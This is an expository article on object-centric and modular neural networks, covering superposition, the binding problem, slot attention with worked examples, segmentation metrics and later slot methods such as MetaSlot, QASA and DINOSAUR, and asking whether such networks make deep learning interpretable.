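# Object-centric and modular neural networks: do separable parts make deep learning understandable?

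## What it would mean to understand a network through its parts

Object-centric and modular neural networks are built from parts that their designers try to keep separate. An object-centric network describes an image as a set of vectors (lists of numbers) called slots, with one object per slot. A modular network contains several sub-networks, each with its own weights, and uses different ones for different inputs. Most deep learning imposes no such divisions. Training adjusts all the weights of one large network until its errors are small, and nobody chooses the resulting internal organisation.

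Advocates of object-centric and modular networks expect them to cope better with new combinations of familiar things and to be understandable part by part. This second property, structural interpretability, means that each part has a role people can describe and that the parts together account for what the network does.

### Why neurons make poor parts

The smallest part of an ordinary network is the neuron, a unit that adds up weighted numbers from the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on one number, its activation. If every neuron represented one thing, reading a network would be tedious but straightforward. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls this idea the "local representation" hypothesis and notes that some neurons seem to encode a specific concept, while many others match no concept that people would recognise.

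A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic (the opposite is monosemantic). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Larger built-in units do not solve the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that attention heads, the units that move information between words in a language model, are also polysemantic, and that whole layers seem too coarse.

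The usual explanation is that networks use distributed representations, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. In an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that this phrase covers two different things. If a network has to represent four colours and four shapes with neurons that are either on or off, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs only eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and represents a green square by switching on "green" and "square". A dense code needs only four, since four binary digits can number sixteen items. A person can read the whole compositional code after learning eight meanings, but needs the full table of sixteen entries to read the dense code, because no neuron in it means anything alone.

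The dense code is an extreme case of superposition: storing more concepts than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The mathematics is short. Give each concept, or feature, a direction W of length one in the space of activations. When features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A later layer reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with Wⱼ. The result is xⱼ plus an error, which is the sum of xᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) over all the other features. The error is zero if the directions are all at right angles to each other, but a space of n dimensions can fit only n such directions. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, their number can grow exponentially with n.

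In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature when only its neighbour is active returns about 0.31 instead of zero, and the nonlinear function has to filter that out. Rare features seldom occur together, so sharing dimensions adds little error.

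Elhage and colleagues were themselves unsure how far this carries over to large networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still treats superposition as a hypothesis. The review reports that directions extracted from a trained network are often much more monosemantic than its neurons, and that some of them demonstrably influence behaviour. So an ordinary network may well have meaningful parts that don't match the units its architecture defines. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that superposition produced both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons in the toy models, so a few monosemantic neurons do not show that a layer is free of superposition. Researchers can either untangle the activations after training or choose an architecture that needs less untangling, which is the aim of slots and modules.

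### The binding problem

The compositional code becomes ambiguous when a scene contains two objects. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere switches on the neurons for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere". An image of a blue cube and a red sphere switches on the same four, so the activations don't show which colour belongs to which shape.

This is a case of the binding problem, which *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes as a network's inability to combine, flexibly and on the spot, information scattered across it. The paper uses an older name for the two-object confusion, the "superposition catastrophe". Superposition here means laying two objects' descriptions on top of each other, and is unrelated to packing many features into few dimensions.

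A local code avoids the confusion by giving "red cube" and "blue sphere" a neuron each, but the number of neurons multiplies with every new property. The neuron for red cubes also has nothing in common with the neuron for red spheres, so what the network learns about one does not transfer to the other. Greff and colleagues therefore want descriptions of different objects to stay separate but share a common format, so that the network can compare them. Slots are the simplest way to get both. One vector holds "red, cube", another holds "blue, sphere", and the two use the same layout. That leaves the harder job of finding the objects in the pixels, which Greff and colleagues call segregation, and the job of reasoning with the slots afterwards, which they call composition.

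Their larger claim, made about the networks of 2020, was that failure to bind is the root cause of neural networks' poor generalisation. This is the weakest part of the case today, because networks can bind without slots. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses one such mechanism, in which "ID" vectors act as tags that link pieces of information by reference. A tag may mean nothing in terms of the network's inputs or outputs, so a researcher who searches only for meaningful vectors will overlook it. The interpretability argument for slots still holds even if ordinary networks bind perfectly well, because slots put the binding where a person can inspect it.

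### Strong links inside, weak links between

The classic explanation of why separate parts make a system easier to understand comes from Herbert Simon, a social scientist who wrote about organisations, organisms and molecules rather than neural networks. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a well-insulated building with good but imperfect insulation between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. In Simon's table of heat flows, neighbouring cubicles within a room exchange heat at a rate of 100, and cubicles on either side of a room wall at a rate of 1 or 2. If temperatures start out uneven, they even out within each room in hours, but across the whole building only after days.

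Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends only on their aggregate behavior over long ones. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the building's temperature over long periods, without tracking individual cubicles. This structure makes the system comprehensible. Simon adds that complex systems without it may largely escape human understanding, because following every interaction would exceed our memory and powers of calculation.

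Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, and he explained why with the example of two watchmakers whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single run and has to start it again whenever he is interrupted. The other builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption undoes only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first man needs roughly four thousand times as long per watch. On this account, evolution favours hierarchies because they have time to form. Training a neural network changes all the weights together and doesn't require stable intermediate parts, so Simon's argument gives little reason to expect near-decomposability in a network unless somebody designs for it.

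The idea has critics even when applied to the kinds of systems Simon wrote about. In an introduction to a reprint of the article, Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch calls the idea "a little optimistic" because the links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear. Their effects are hard to predict in any general way, and even a weak link can matter.

An experiment with artificial networks gives that worry some numbers. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two modules of 100 neurons and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or even alike, so the modules needed to exchange a single bit. The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules, and scored the separation of the wiring as

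Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. On two of their three measures, the modules began to specialise in their own digits only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections in place. At Q = 0.35, which looks very modular on a wiring diagram, there was little or no specialisation. In a follow-up with smaller modules, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, again found only weak specialisation above Q = 0.4. They also found that it depended on how separable the inputs were and how scarce neurons and connections were. These are toy networks, and larger ones may behave differently. But separate wiring clearly does not guarantee separate jobs, and *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a similar result for networks with parallel modules: ordinary end-to-end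 training was not enough to make them specialise well.

### Dividing data, dividing computation, nesting

Slots divide the data, but the same weights typically process every slot, and only the contents differ. The network that reads the slots afterwards may still be as hard to separate into parts as any other.

Modules divide the computation, and a component called a router selects which modules process an input. The largest examples are mixture-of-experts language models, where a router activates a few sub-networks, called experts, for each word or word fragment. Engineers adopted this design mainly to save computation, as *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out, so any gain in clarity is a by-product.

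Nesting puts parts inside wholes, such as a wheel in a car in a street. It is the closest of these divisions to Simon's hierarchy, in which subsystems contain smaller subsystems down to some lowest level, though he concedes that the choice of that level is somewhat arbitrary. Capsule networks, whose groups of neurons represent parts and wholes, are the best-known attempt to build nesting into a network. One network can combine all of these divisions.

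### Two benefits that can come apart

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. A model trained only on red cubes and blue spheres does this if it also handles blue cubes correctly. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) test this strictly in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*. In one of their artificial image worlds, shape, size and material combine into 192 possible objects. They reserve 20% of these for the test and train on smaller and smaller selections of the rest, so that every property in the test appears in training but none of the test objects do.

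Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it.

If a network stores colour and shape separately, it needs nothing new to represent a blue cube, and a person trying to understand it has only colours and shapes to learn. This is why the two claims are often made together, but neither benefit implies the other. Kapl and colleagues also trained a question-answering model that received the true properties of every visible object instead of an image, which is about as readable as an input can be. With enough capacity, the model was almost perfect on familiar combinations of properties. But its accuracy on new combinations dropped notably as the training data became less varied, because it had still learned habits tied to the combinations it had seen.

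A network can generalise compositionally before anyone understands how it does so. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A network that has really solved this task gives the right answer for pairs of numbers it never trained on, which is a simple form of compositional generalisation. This network used Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only in retrospect.

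### Three working tests

Reverse engineering, in Sharkey and colleagues' account, takes three steps: decompose the system, describe what the components do, and check the descriptions. An architecture with built-in parts offers a decomposition at no extra cost. The description and the checking still have to be done, and three questions cover them:

1. Does each part have one describable role?
2. Does changing the part have the effect its description predicts?
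3. Do the parts together account for the behaviour?

To find out what role a part plays, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that tests what information the part's activations contain. It is easy to read too much into the results. Olah's local code has no neuron for "red", but a probe can detect red without error by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. Similarly, if a probe recovers an object's colour from a slot, the slot may also contain the colour of the object next to it. To show that a part has a single role, experimenters also have to check that it doesn't contain other information.

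Changing a part gives stronger evidence of what it does than observing it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) consider support for intervention a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, which show how one could alter the thing they explain. In practice, researchers delete a part, overwrite it with activity from another input, or push it in a chosen direction. If a slot holds the red cube, editing its colour to green should turn the cube green and leave the sphere unchanged. Deletion alone can mislead. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience research showing that studies of single lesions may give insufficient, or even biased, evidence of what a region does.

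The most demanding question is whether the parts explain the whole network. Every slot might have a clear role and respond correctly to edits, while the computation that determines the output happens in the layers that combine the slots. The parts explain the network only if descriptions of them and their connections let a person predict what it will do, including on new inputs.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a neural network has a single correct decomposition. They compare it to an animal, in which a biologist can treat a firing neuron as a simple component or study its ion channels. They make the same point about sparse autoencoders, models that split a network's activations into many rarely active features. Depending on their settings, these models produce a few broad features or many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that this discrepancy, which researchers often treat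 as a defect, may only mean that different purposes call for different decompositions, and that one that helps to control a model's outputs need not be the one that helps to detect deception.

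## How slot attention divides an image into objects

Slots can record which colour belongs to which shape if something has first sorted the image into objects. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, now the most widely used method for this sorting. It takes a set of feature vectors computed from an image and returns a small set of slots. The model is trained to rebuild each image from its slots with as little error as possible, so nobody has to mark the objects in the training images.

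### Why rebuilding an image favours objects

A network could in principle copy a picture without finding any objects in it. *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an earlier object-centric model of the same name, gives a reason to expect objects anyway. A network of limited size should do better by applying the same weights repeatedly to parts with a common structure than by handling the whole scene at once.

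They tested this on rendered images of a room with one to three objects in view, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One version received correct masks for the pieces of the scene (floor, sky, walls and objects) and rebuilt each piece separately. A second rebuilt the whole image in one pass, and a third received masks from a different image. The version with correct masks had a clearly lower error than the single-pass version, which blurred objects and sometimes left them out. The version with the wrong masks had the highest error. So a model that chooses its own masks can lower its error by drawing them along object boundaries.

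MONet finds its masks one after another. For every pixel it tracks a "scope" s, the fraction of the pixel that no mask has covered yet. The scope starts at 1. At each step a network outputs a fraction α for the pixel. The new mask is s·α at that pixel, and the scope shrinks to s·(1 − α).

IODINE, the model of *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (2019), starts from a guess about the whole image and refines it over several rounds, according to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020). In each round it decodes the image, compares the result with the original and encodes again, which is slow. Slot attention also refines its result repeatedly, but without decoding the image in each round. Locatello and colleagues report that training on the same set of images with eight graphics processors took about 24 hours for slot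 attention and roughly seven days for IODINE.

### The algorithm

An encoder first turns the image into N feature vectors x₁, …, x_N, one for each location. In the original paper, the encoder is a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters over the whole image. Slot attention treats the vectors as an unordered set, so the encoder adds information to each vector about its location's distance from the four edges.

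The model then creates K slots s₁, …, s_K by drawing random vectors from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread it has learned. Because all slots come from the same distribution, none has a preset role, and a user can add slots after training. The randomness is necessary because two identical slots would receive identical updates and stay identical.

Three learned linear maps prepare the comparison. Each feature vector yields a key k(xᵢ), used for matching, and a value v(xᵢ), the content that it passes on. Each slot yields a query q(sⱼ). The match between location i and slot j is

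Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ) / √D

where D is the length of the key and query vectors. A softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to one, then runs over the slots:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)  (sum over all slots l)

The slots compete because the shares of each location add up to one, so a slot can only increase its share by reducing the others' shares. For the same reason, the slots together have to cover the entire image.

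To collect its content, each slot divides its shares by their total and takes a weighted mean of the values:

Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₗ Aₗⱼ  (sum over all locations l)

uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)

Without the division, a slot covering a large object would receive a much larger update than one covering a small object. Locatello and colleagues found that taking the mean instead of a weighted sum made training more stable and improved the masks.

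A gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep, combines uⱼ with the slot's previous vector. Another small network then adds a correction. The updated slots produce new queries, and the cycle repeats. The original training used three rounds. After the first round, a slot typically still covers parts of several objects. The slots divide the image into individual objects in the second round.

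Every slot passes through the same weights, so shuffling the initial slots only shuffles the results. "Slot 3" therefore has no fixed meaning. It may hold a cube in one image and a sphere in the next, and a new random draw of the initial slots can change its contents for the same image. All slots share the same format, though, so a person who learns to read one can read them all.

### One step by hand

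In a small example, an image has three locations. The first two belong to a red cube, and each has (1, 0) as both its key and its value. The third belongs to a blue sphere and has (0, 1) for both. The two slots have queries (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the scale factor is 1 instead of √D.

At the first location, the scores are 2 for the first slot and 0 for the second. The first slot's share is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and the second slot gets the remaining 0.12. The same calculation gives the shares at the other locations.

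| | Cube, location 1 | Cube, location 2 | Sphere, location 3 | Total share | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.88 | (0.94, 0.06) |
| Second slot | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.12 | (0.21, 0.79) |

Dividing the first slot's shares by 1.88 gives weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, which produce the mean in the last column. The second slot's mean is more mixed because the slot takes a small share of each cube location and has only one sphere location to outweigh them.

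Ordinary attention applies the softmax over the locations, separately for each query. In this example it would give the same weights, because the two queries mirror each other. The methods differ when both queries match the same object best. Suppose the second query is (1, 0) instead of (0, 2). Under ordinary attention the second slot's mean is (0.84, 0.16), so both slots mostly describe the cube. Under slot attention the first slot has the higher score at the cube locations and gets a weight of 0.73 at each, while both slots get 0.5 at the sphere. The second slot's mean becomes (0.52, 0.48). Nearly half of it now comes from the sphere, although its query matches the cube better, and later rounds can widen the difference between the slots. The first slot also becomes less specific to the cube, with a mean of (0.75, 0.25). When Locatello and colleagues applied the softmax over the locations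 instead, performance fell significantly.

Slot attention also resembles k-means, a standard method that assigns data points to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats. Soft k-means lets a point belong partly to several centres. Slots act as the centres, but slot attention learns both its measure of similarity and its update. It separates objects less well without these learned parts. If the means in the table served directly as the next queries, the first slot's share of each cube location would fall from 0.88 to 0.67, because the new queries are shorter. When Locatello and colleagues reduced their model to a form of soft k-means, its segmentation score on simple rendered scenes dropped from 98.8% to 75.5%.

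### From slots back to pixels

The decoder handles each slot separately, with the same weights. It copies the slot vector to every cell of a grid, adds position information and expands the grid to the size of the image. For each pixel p it outputs a colour cⱼ(p) and a mask score aⱼ(p). A softmax over the slots turns the scores into masks, which then mix the colours:

mⱼ(p) = exp(aⱼ(p)) / Σₗ exp(aₗ(p))

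x̂(p) = Σⱼ mⱼ(p) cⱼ(p)

The loss is the mean squared difference between x̂ and the original image. Training adjusts the encoder, the slot attention module and the decoder together to reduce this loss.

Nothing in these formulas refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues note that slot attention does not distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by region of the image, so the training task has to lead it to group by object. Later theoretical work proves that a model can recover the true objects under specific assumptions. On Tetrominoes, a set of images of simple block shapes, one of Locatello and colleagues' five training runs divided the images into stripes instead. On rendered scenes, most runs spread the background evenly over all the slots. When they trained five models with more slots than the scenes needed, only one put the background in its own slot. Even on the easiest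 images, then, each slot corresponds only roughly to one object, because a slot for a cube usually also helps draw the floor.

Slot attention can also be trained with labels. Locatello and colleagues replaced the decoder with a small classifier that predicted each object's position, shape, material, colour and size. The attention shares still separated the objects reasonably well, although the training used no masks or reconstruction. The researchers suggest that inspecting these shares could help people debug a model, but say more work is needed to establish how far the shares explain its predictions.

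### Two scores for object masks

To check whether the masks match real objects, researchers compare them with masks drawn by people or produced by rendering software. The older score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It considers every pair of pixels and checks whether the predicted and the true masks agree on putting the two in the same group or in different groups. If R is the fraction of pairs on which they agree and E is the agreement expected by chance, then

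ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. The foreground version, FG-ARI, only uses pixels that belong to true objects and ignores the background.

The mean best overlap (mBO) starts from the true objects. For each true mask T it finds the predicted mask P with the largest overlap, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together, and averages the result over all G objects:

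mBO = (1/G) Σ_T max_P |T ∩ P| / |T ∪ P|

Suppose an image contains two objects of 100 pixels each. A model gives each object its own slot, but each slot's mask also covers 100 pixels of background. FG-ARI is a perfect 1 because it ignores background pixels, while mean best overlap (mBO) is 0.5. mBO also has a weakness, because the same predicted mask can be the best match for several objects.

Recent papers often leave FG-ARI out for this reason. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) add that the metric favours masks that lump objects together. They cite their own method as a warning, since it raised FG-ARI from 32.24 to 64.11 on one set of crowded rendered scenes.

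### The original results

Locatello and colleagues tested slot attention on three artificial image datasets. Each CLEVR6 image contains up to six plain rendered solids, Multi-dSprites has flat coloured shapes, and Tetrominoes has block shapes. The scores below are FG-ARI percentages. "Slot MLP" is a control in which an ordinary network outputs all the slots at once in a fixed order.

| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
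|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 (without the striped run) |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

Slot attention matched or beat its predecessors while training much faster. It also worked without colour, scoring 98.5% on a greyscale version of CLEVR6. A model trained on scenes with at most six objects still segmented scenes with up to ten when given eleven slots instead of seven. Extra rounds of attention helped most on these fuller scenes.

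These early results come from clean images of simple solids or flat shapes, and Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSlot*, measured an FG-ARI of 38.6 and an mBO of 27.7 for plain slot attention. This was even though the slot attention model had help from a backbone, a vision model trained beforehand, and reconstructed its features instead of pixels.

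### Too many slots, or too few

Most slot models use the same number of slots for every image. A model with seven slots tends to split a single large train into pieces, and if the image has twenty objects, some slots have to hold several. A few spare slots did only slight harm on CLEVR6, but they do more harm on photographs. In *QASA*, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on COCO with 33 slots, enough for the most crowded image plus the background, and it reached a mean best overlap (mBO) of only 25.5.

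MetaSlot, Liu and colleagues' method, removes duplicate slots. It keeps a list of 512 prototypes, each a typical slot vector learned from the whole dataset. After a first pass of slot attention, it matches every slot to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only the first. The prototypes matched to the remaining slots become the starting slots for a second pass. During this pass, MetaSlot adds noise to the image features and reduces the noise each round.

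On COCO, MetaSlot raised mBO from 27.7 to 29.5 and FG-ARI from 38.6 to 40.3. Without duplicate removal, the scores were 28.5 and 38.2, so this step accounts for the whole gain in FG-ARI and about half of the gain in mBO. On a set of videos, MetaSlot raised FG-ARI by 18.3 points but mBO by only 2.9, which suggests that it grouped the pixels of objects much better but outlined the objects only slightly better. With one type of decoder, however, FG-ARI on textured synthetic scenes fell from 82.7 to 77.6.

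The prototypes make slots easier to label. Liu and colleagues show one that consistently starts slots for keyboards and another that does so for umbrellas. But two umbrellas in one photograph may match the same prototype, and the rule would then delete one of their slots before the second pass. The prototypes also tie slots to kinds of object, which Locatello and colleagues had set out to avoid because they thought such specialisation could harm generalisation.

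QASA avoids prototypes and judges each slot by its attention. It looks at the patches of the image where a slot has the largest share of any slot, and computes

Q = (the slot's share in those patches) / (the slot's share in the whole image)

In the worked example, the first slot scores 1.76/1.88, or 0.94, and the second 0.88/1.12, or 0.79. A slot that spreads thinly over the image scores low. During training, QASA adds slots in order of quality until they cover 80% of the patches, and skips any slot that mostly repeats what the chosen ones already cover. The other slots contribute almost nothing to the decoder's output. After training, QASA stops selecting and all the slots take part, but some no longer have the largest share of any patch, so the number in use varies from image to image.

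This selection raised the 33-slot model's mBO on COCO from 25.5 to 36.7. Nearly all of the gain came from ranking by quality, since the coverage rule alone left the score at 25.3. The table compares QASA with SPOT, a strong model with a fixed number of slots. VOC contains photographs that usually show one or a few prominent objects. MOVi-C consists of rendered scenes with 3 to 10 objects, and MOVi-E of rendered scenes with 11 to 23.

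| mBO | COCO | VOC | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, fixed number | 35.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 | 40.1 |
| QASA, variable number | 36.7 | 49.7 | 46.9 | 39.1 |

A variable number of slots therefore helps a little on photographs but not on the rendered scenes. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower range of object counts in rendered scenes, where a well-chosen fixed number is hard to beat. They also report that QASA beat earlier methods with a variable number, including MetaSlot, by an average of 8.4 points, but QASA used a stronger decoder in that comparison. With the same simple type of decoder as the others, it led by 4.7 points. The main practical benefit may be avoiding the search for the right number of slots for each dataset.

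### Several slots on one object

The softmax makes slots compete, but nothing in slot attention joins two slots that end up sharing an object. Chatzisavvas and colleagues add a merging step. They treat the attention shares p and q of two slots as soft masks and measure their overlap:

overlap = Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ)  (sums over all patches n)

The two slots in the worked example overlap by 0.12. Two slots that split every patch evenly would score one third, which is the maximum because the shares of a patch cannot add up to more than one. A sensible threshold must therefore be well below the values familiar from ordinary mask overlap, and the researchers estimate it from the overlaps that occur during training.

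If the overlap between the two most overlapping slots exceeds the threshold, the method merges them into one. The merged slot's vector is the average of the two original vectors, weighted by each slot's total share of the image, and its attention map is the sum of the original maps. The method then recomputes the overlaps and repeats until no overlap exceeds the threshold. Merging begins only after the slots have settled during training, since early overlaps are mostly noise.

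Chatzisavvas and colleagues added this merging step to DINOSAUR, a slot model for photographs. Merging only after training raised mBO on VOC from 44.0 to 46.0, but the baseline varied by 1.9 points between runs, so this gain could be partly luck. Merging during training as well raised the score to 47.8. On MOVi-C, the same two changes raised mBO from 42.4 to 44.5 and then to 48.4.

A control experiment helps explain why merging surplus slots works. The researchers switched off the surplus slots without merging their contents and measured a version of mBO that scores whole categories, such as all the dogs in an image, instead of individual objects. The model scored 51.15, almost the same as the unmodified model's 51.2, while merging gave 55.34. The surplus slots evidently held information that belonged with the object.

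This failure matters for interpretability because it undermines the test of changing a part and checking the effect. If an object's description is spread over three slots, deleting one slot removes only a piece of the object. In picture-editing examples from Chatzisavvas and colleagues, deleting an object's slot leaves remnants in the unmodified model but removes the object completely in the version that merges slots. They judged these edits by eye and did not score them. Merging cannot help when a scene contains more objects than slots.

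### Signals that lie on top of each other

Slot attention divides locations among slots, which suits photographs because one object usually hides whatever is behind it. In a sound recording, however, a loud voice and a quiet one are present at the same moments. Houba (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, finds that in such additive mixtures several slots often settle on the strongest source, leaving weaker sources without a slot. The softmax can push slots towards different moments, but the loud voice dominates at those moments too. Ordinary slot attention also keeps no record of what other slots have already accounted for.

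Houba's remedy, evidence depletion, introduces such a record. Each input element i, such as a short stretch of sound, carries an evidence value eᵢ that starts at 1. The slots take turns. When a slot's turn comes, the method multiplies each element's features by eᵢ and adds a multiple of log eᵢ to its attention score, so that elements with little evidence left attract little attention. The softmax here runs over the elements, as in ordinary attention, because only one slot is active at a time. Afterwards the evidence shrinks according to the attention α that each element received:

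eᵢ ← eᵢ · (1 − αᵢ)

MONet shrinks its scope by the same rule. In the worked example, the first slot's weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 would leave evidence of 0.53, 0.53 and 0.94, which steers the next slot towards the sphere. Using αᵢ² instead of αᵢ would remove less evidence, leaving 0.78, 0.78 and almost 1.

Houba counts a collapse when at least two active slots attend most strongly to the same element. In artificial mixtures of real everyday sound recordings, this happened in 29% of mixtures with standard slot attention and 5% with evidence depletion. When slots took turns without the evidence record, the rate rose to 93%. The gentler version did not help on these recordings either, at 31%, and Houba has no general rule for choosing between the two versions.

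This measure favours the method somewhat, since evidence depletion directly discourages slots from attending to the same place. Better evidence comes from simulated data for LISA, a planned gravitational-wave detector in space, where many sources overlap and differ greatly in strength. With the gentler version, Houba found that the similarity between the slots' attention patterns, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.99 to 0.08. The model also estimated the sources' properties more accurately. Its average error score for their frequencies fell from 0.34 to 0.05, compared with 0.14 for taking turns alone.

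Adding training penalties for overlapping slots, a simpler fix than evidence depletion, worked better than Houba suggests by calling it insufficient. On three kinds of artificial signal, the best combination of penalties cut the collapse rate of standard slot attention from 22–32% to 6–11%, compared with 1–7% for evidence depletion. Houba did not test evidence depletion on images of separate objects, where the problem it addresses should be much milder.

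## Slots on photographs and video, and the challenge from segmentation models

Slot attention divides plain rendered scenes into objects almost perfectly, but it fails on photographs when it has to reconstruct their pixels, producing masks that form stripes or blocks and don't follow the objects. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) introduced DINOSAUR, a model that made slots work on everyday photographs by changing what the decoder has to reconstruct. Many later slot models build on it.

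### Why pixels are the wrong target

A model trained to reconstruct pixels can reduce its error quickly by getting the colours of each region roughly right. This also finds the objects if each one has its own colour. But a person in a white shirt and dark trousers has several colours, and may share one with the sofa. Seitzer and colleagues therefore suspected that pixel error is too weak a signal for finding objects in textured scenes.

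They first tested whether a stronger encoder would solve the problem, using a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them. Training it from scratch failed. Starting from pretrained weights gave striped masks, whether or not the weights could change during training. Good input features did not help while the model was trained to reconstruct pixels.

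DINOSAUR still takes an image as input, but its decoder has to rebuild the patch features of a frozen backbone. The backbone is usually DINO, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on the ImageNet photo collection. DINO's training rewards similar outputs for different crops and distortions of the same photograph, and the resulting features vary little within an object even where its colours do. If h stands for the patch features and z for the slots, the loss is

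L = ‖Decoder(z) − h‖²

The simpler of DINOSAUR's two decoders works like the pixel decoder of the original slot attention model, except that it predicts a feature vector for every patch instead of a colour for every pixel. Its masks are coarse because each photograph is divided into only 14 by 14 patches.

### What the slots learn and what they inherit

DINOSAUR uses a pretrained DINO backbone both to encode the image and to supply the target features that the model learns to reconstruct. To separate these roles, Seitzer and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional encoder from scratch and kept DINO only for the target. On COCO, this version reached a mean best overlap (mBO) of 27.9, against 27.7 with the pretrained encoder. So objects emerge because of the target. The target doesn't have to come from DINO, since three other pretraining methods gave mBO scores between 27.6 and 28.1.

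The backbone's features already contain some of the grouping, and simple clustering shows roughly how much. In *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) ran k-means on each COCO image's patch features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. This scored 27.4 on FG-ARI and 24.7 on mBO, while a slot model with a frozen DINOv2 backbone scored 42.5 and 28.8. This rough comparison suggests that the slots mainly learn to tell objects apart, and that much of the accuracy of the outlines comes from the backbone.

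The slots also inherit the backbone's tendency to group things by kind. In DINOv2, the features for two people's heads can be more similar than the features for one person's head and arm. A slot may therefore hold all the people in a picture instead of a single person.

The choice of decoder can make this worse. DINOSAUR's second decoder is a transformer that predicts the patches one after another and uses all the slots at once. On COCO it raised mBO more for whole categories (from 30.9 to 39.7) than for individual objects (from 27.7 to 31.6). The simple decoder separates individuals better, though its outlines are looser. A slot that holds "the dogs" has a describable role, but someone who edits it to change one dog will change them all.

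### Fine-tuning and transfer to new images

Seitzer and colleagues kept the backbone frozen because slots stopped following objects when they trained it. The encoder's features were also the target, so training could reduce the error by making the features easier to predict instead of making the slots describe them better. Didolkar and colleagues avoided this in FT-DINOSAUR by using two copies of the backbone. One stays frozen and supplies the target, while the other is the encoder and is trained along with the slots.

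They also reduced the decoder's computation by decoding only the few slots most likely to occupy each patch. They finished with a short stage of training on larger images, which gave a finer grid of 37 by 37 patches. The scores are for COCO.

| Version | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder | 42.5 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, adjusted training settings | 48.5 | 30.7 |
| With the cheaper decoder | 46.4 | 32.0 |
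| With larger images as well | 46.6 | 35.6 |

Fine-tuning mostly improved the separation of objects, while the finer grid mostly improved their outlines. Fine-tuning also weakened the features' tendency to group objects by kind. When Didolkar and colleagues repeated the k-means test on the fine-tuned features, FG-ARI rose from 27.4 to 34.0.

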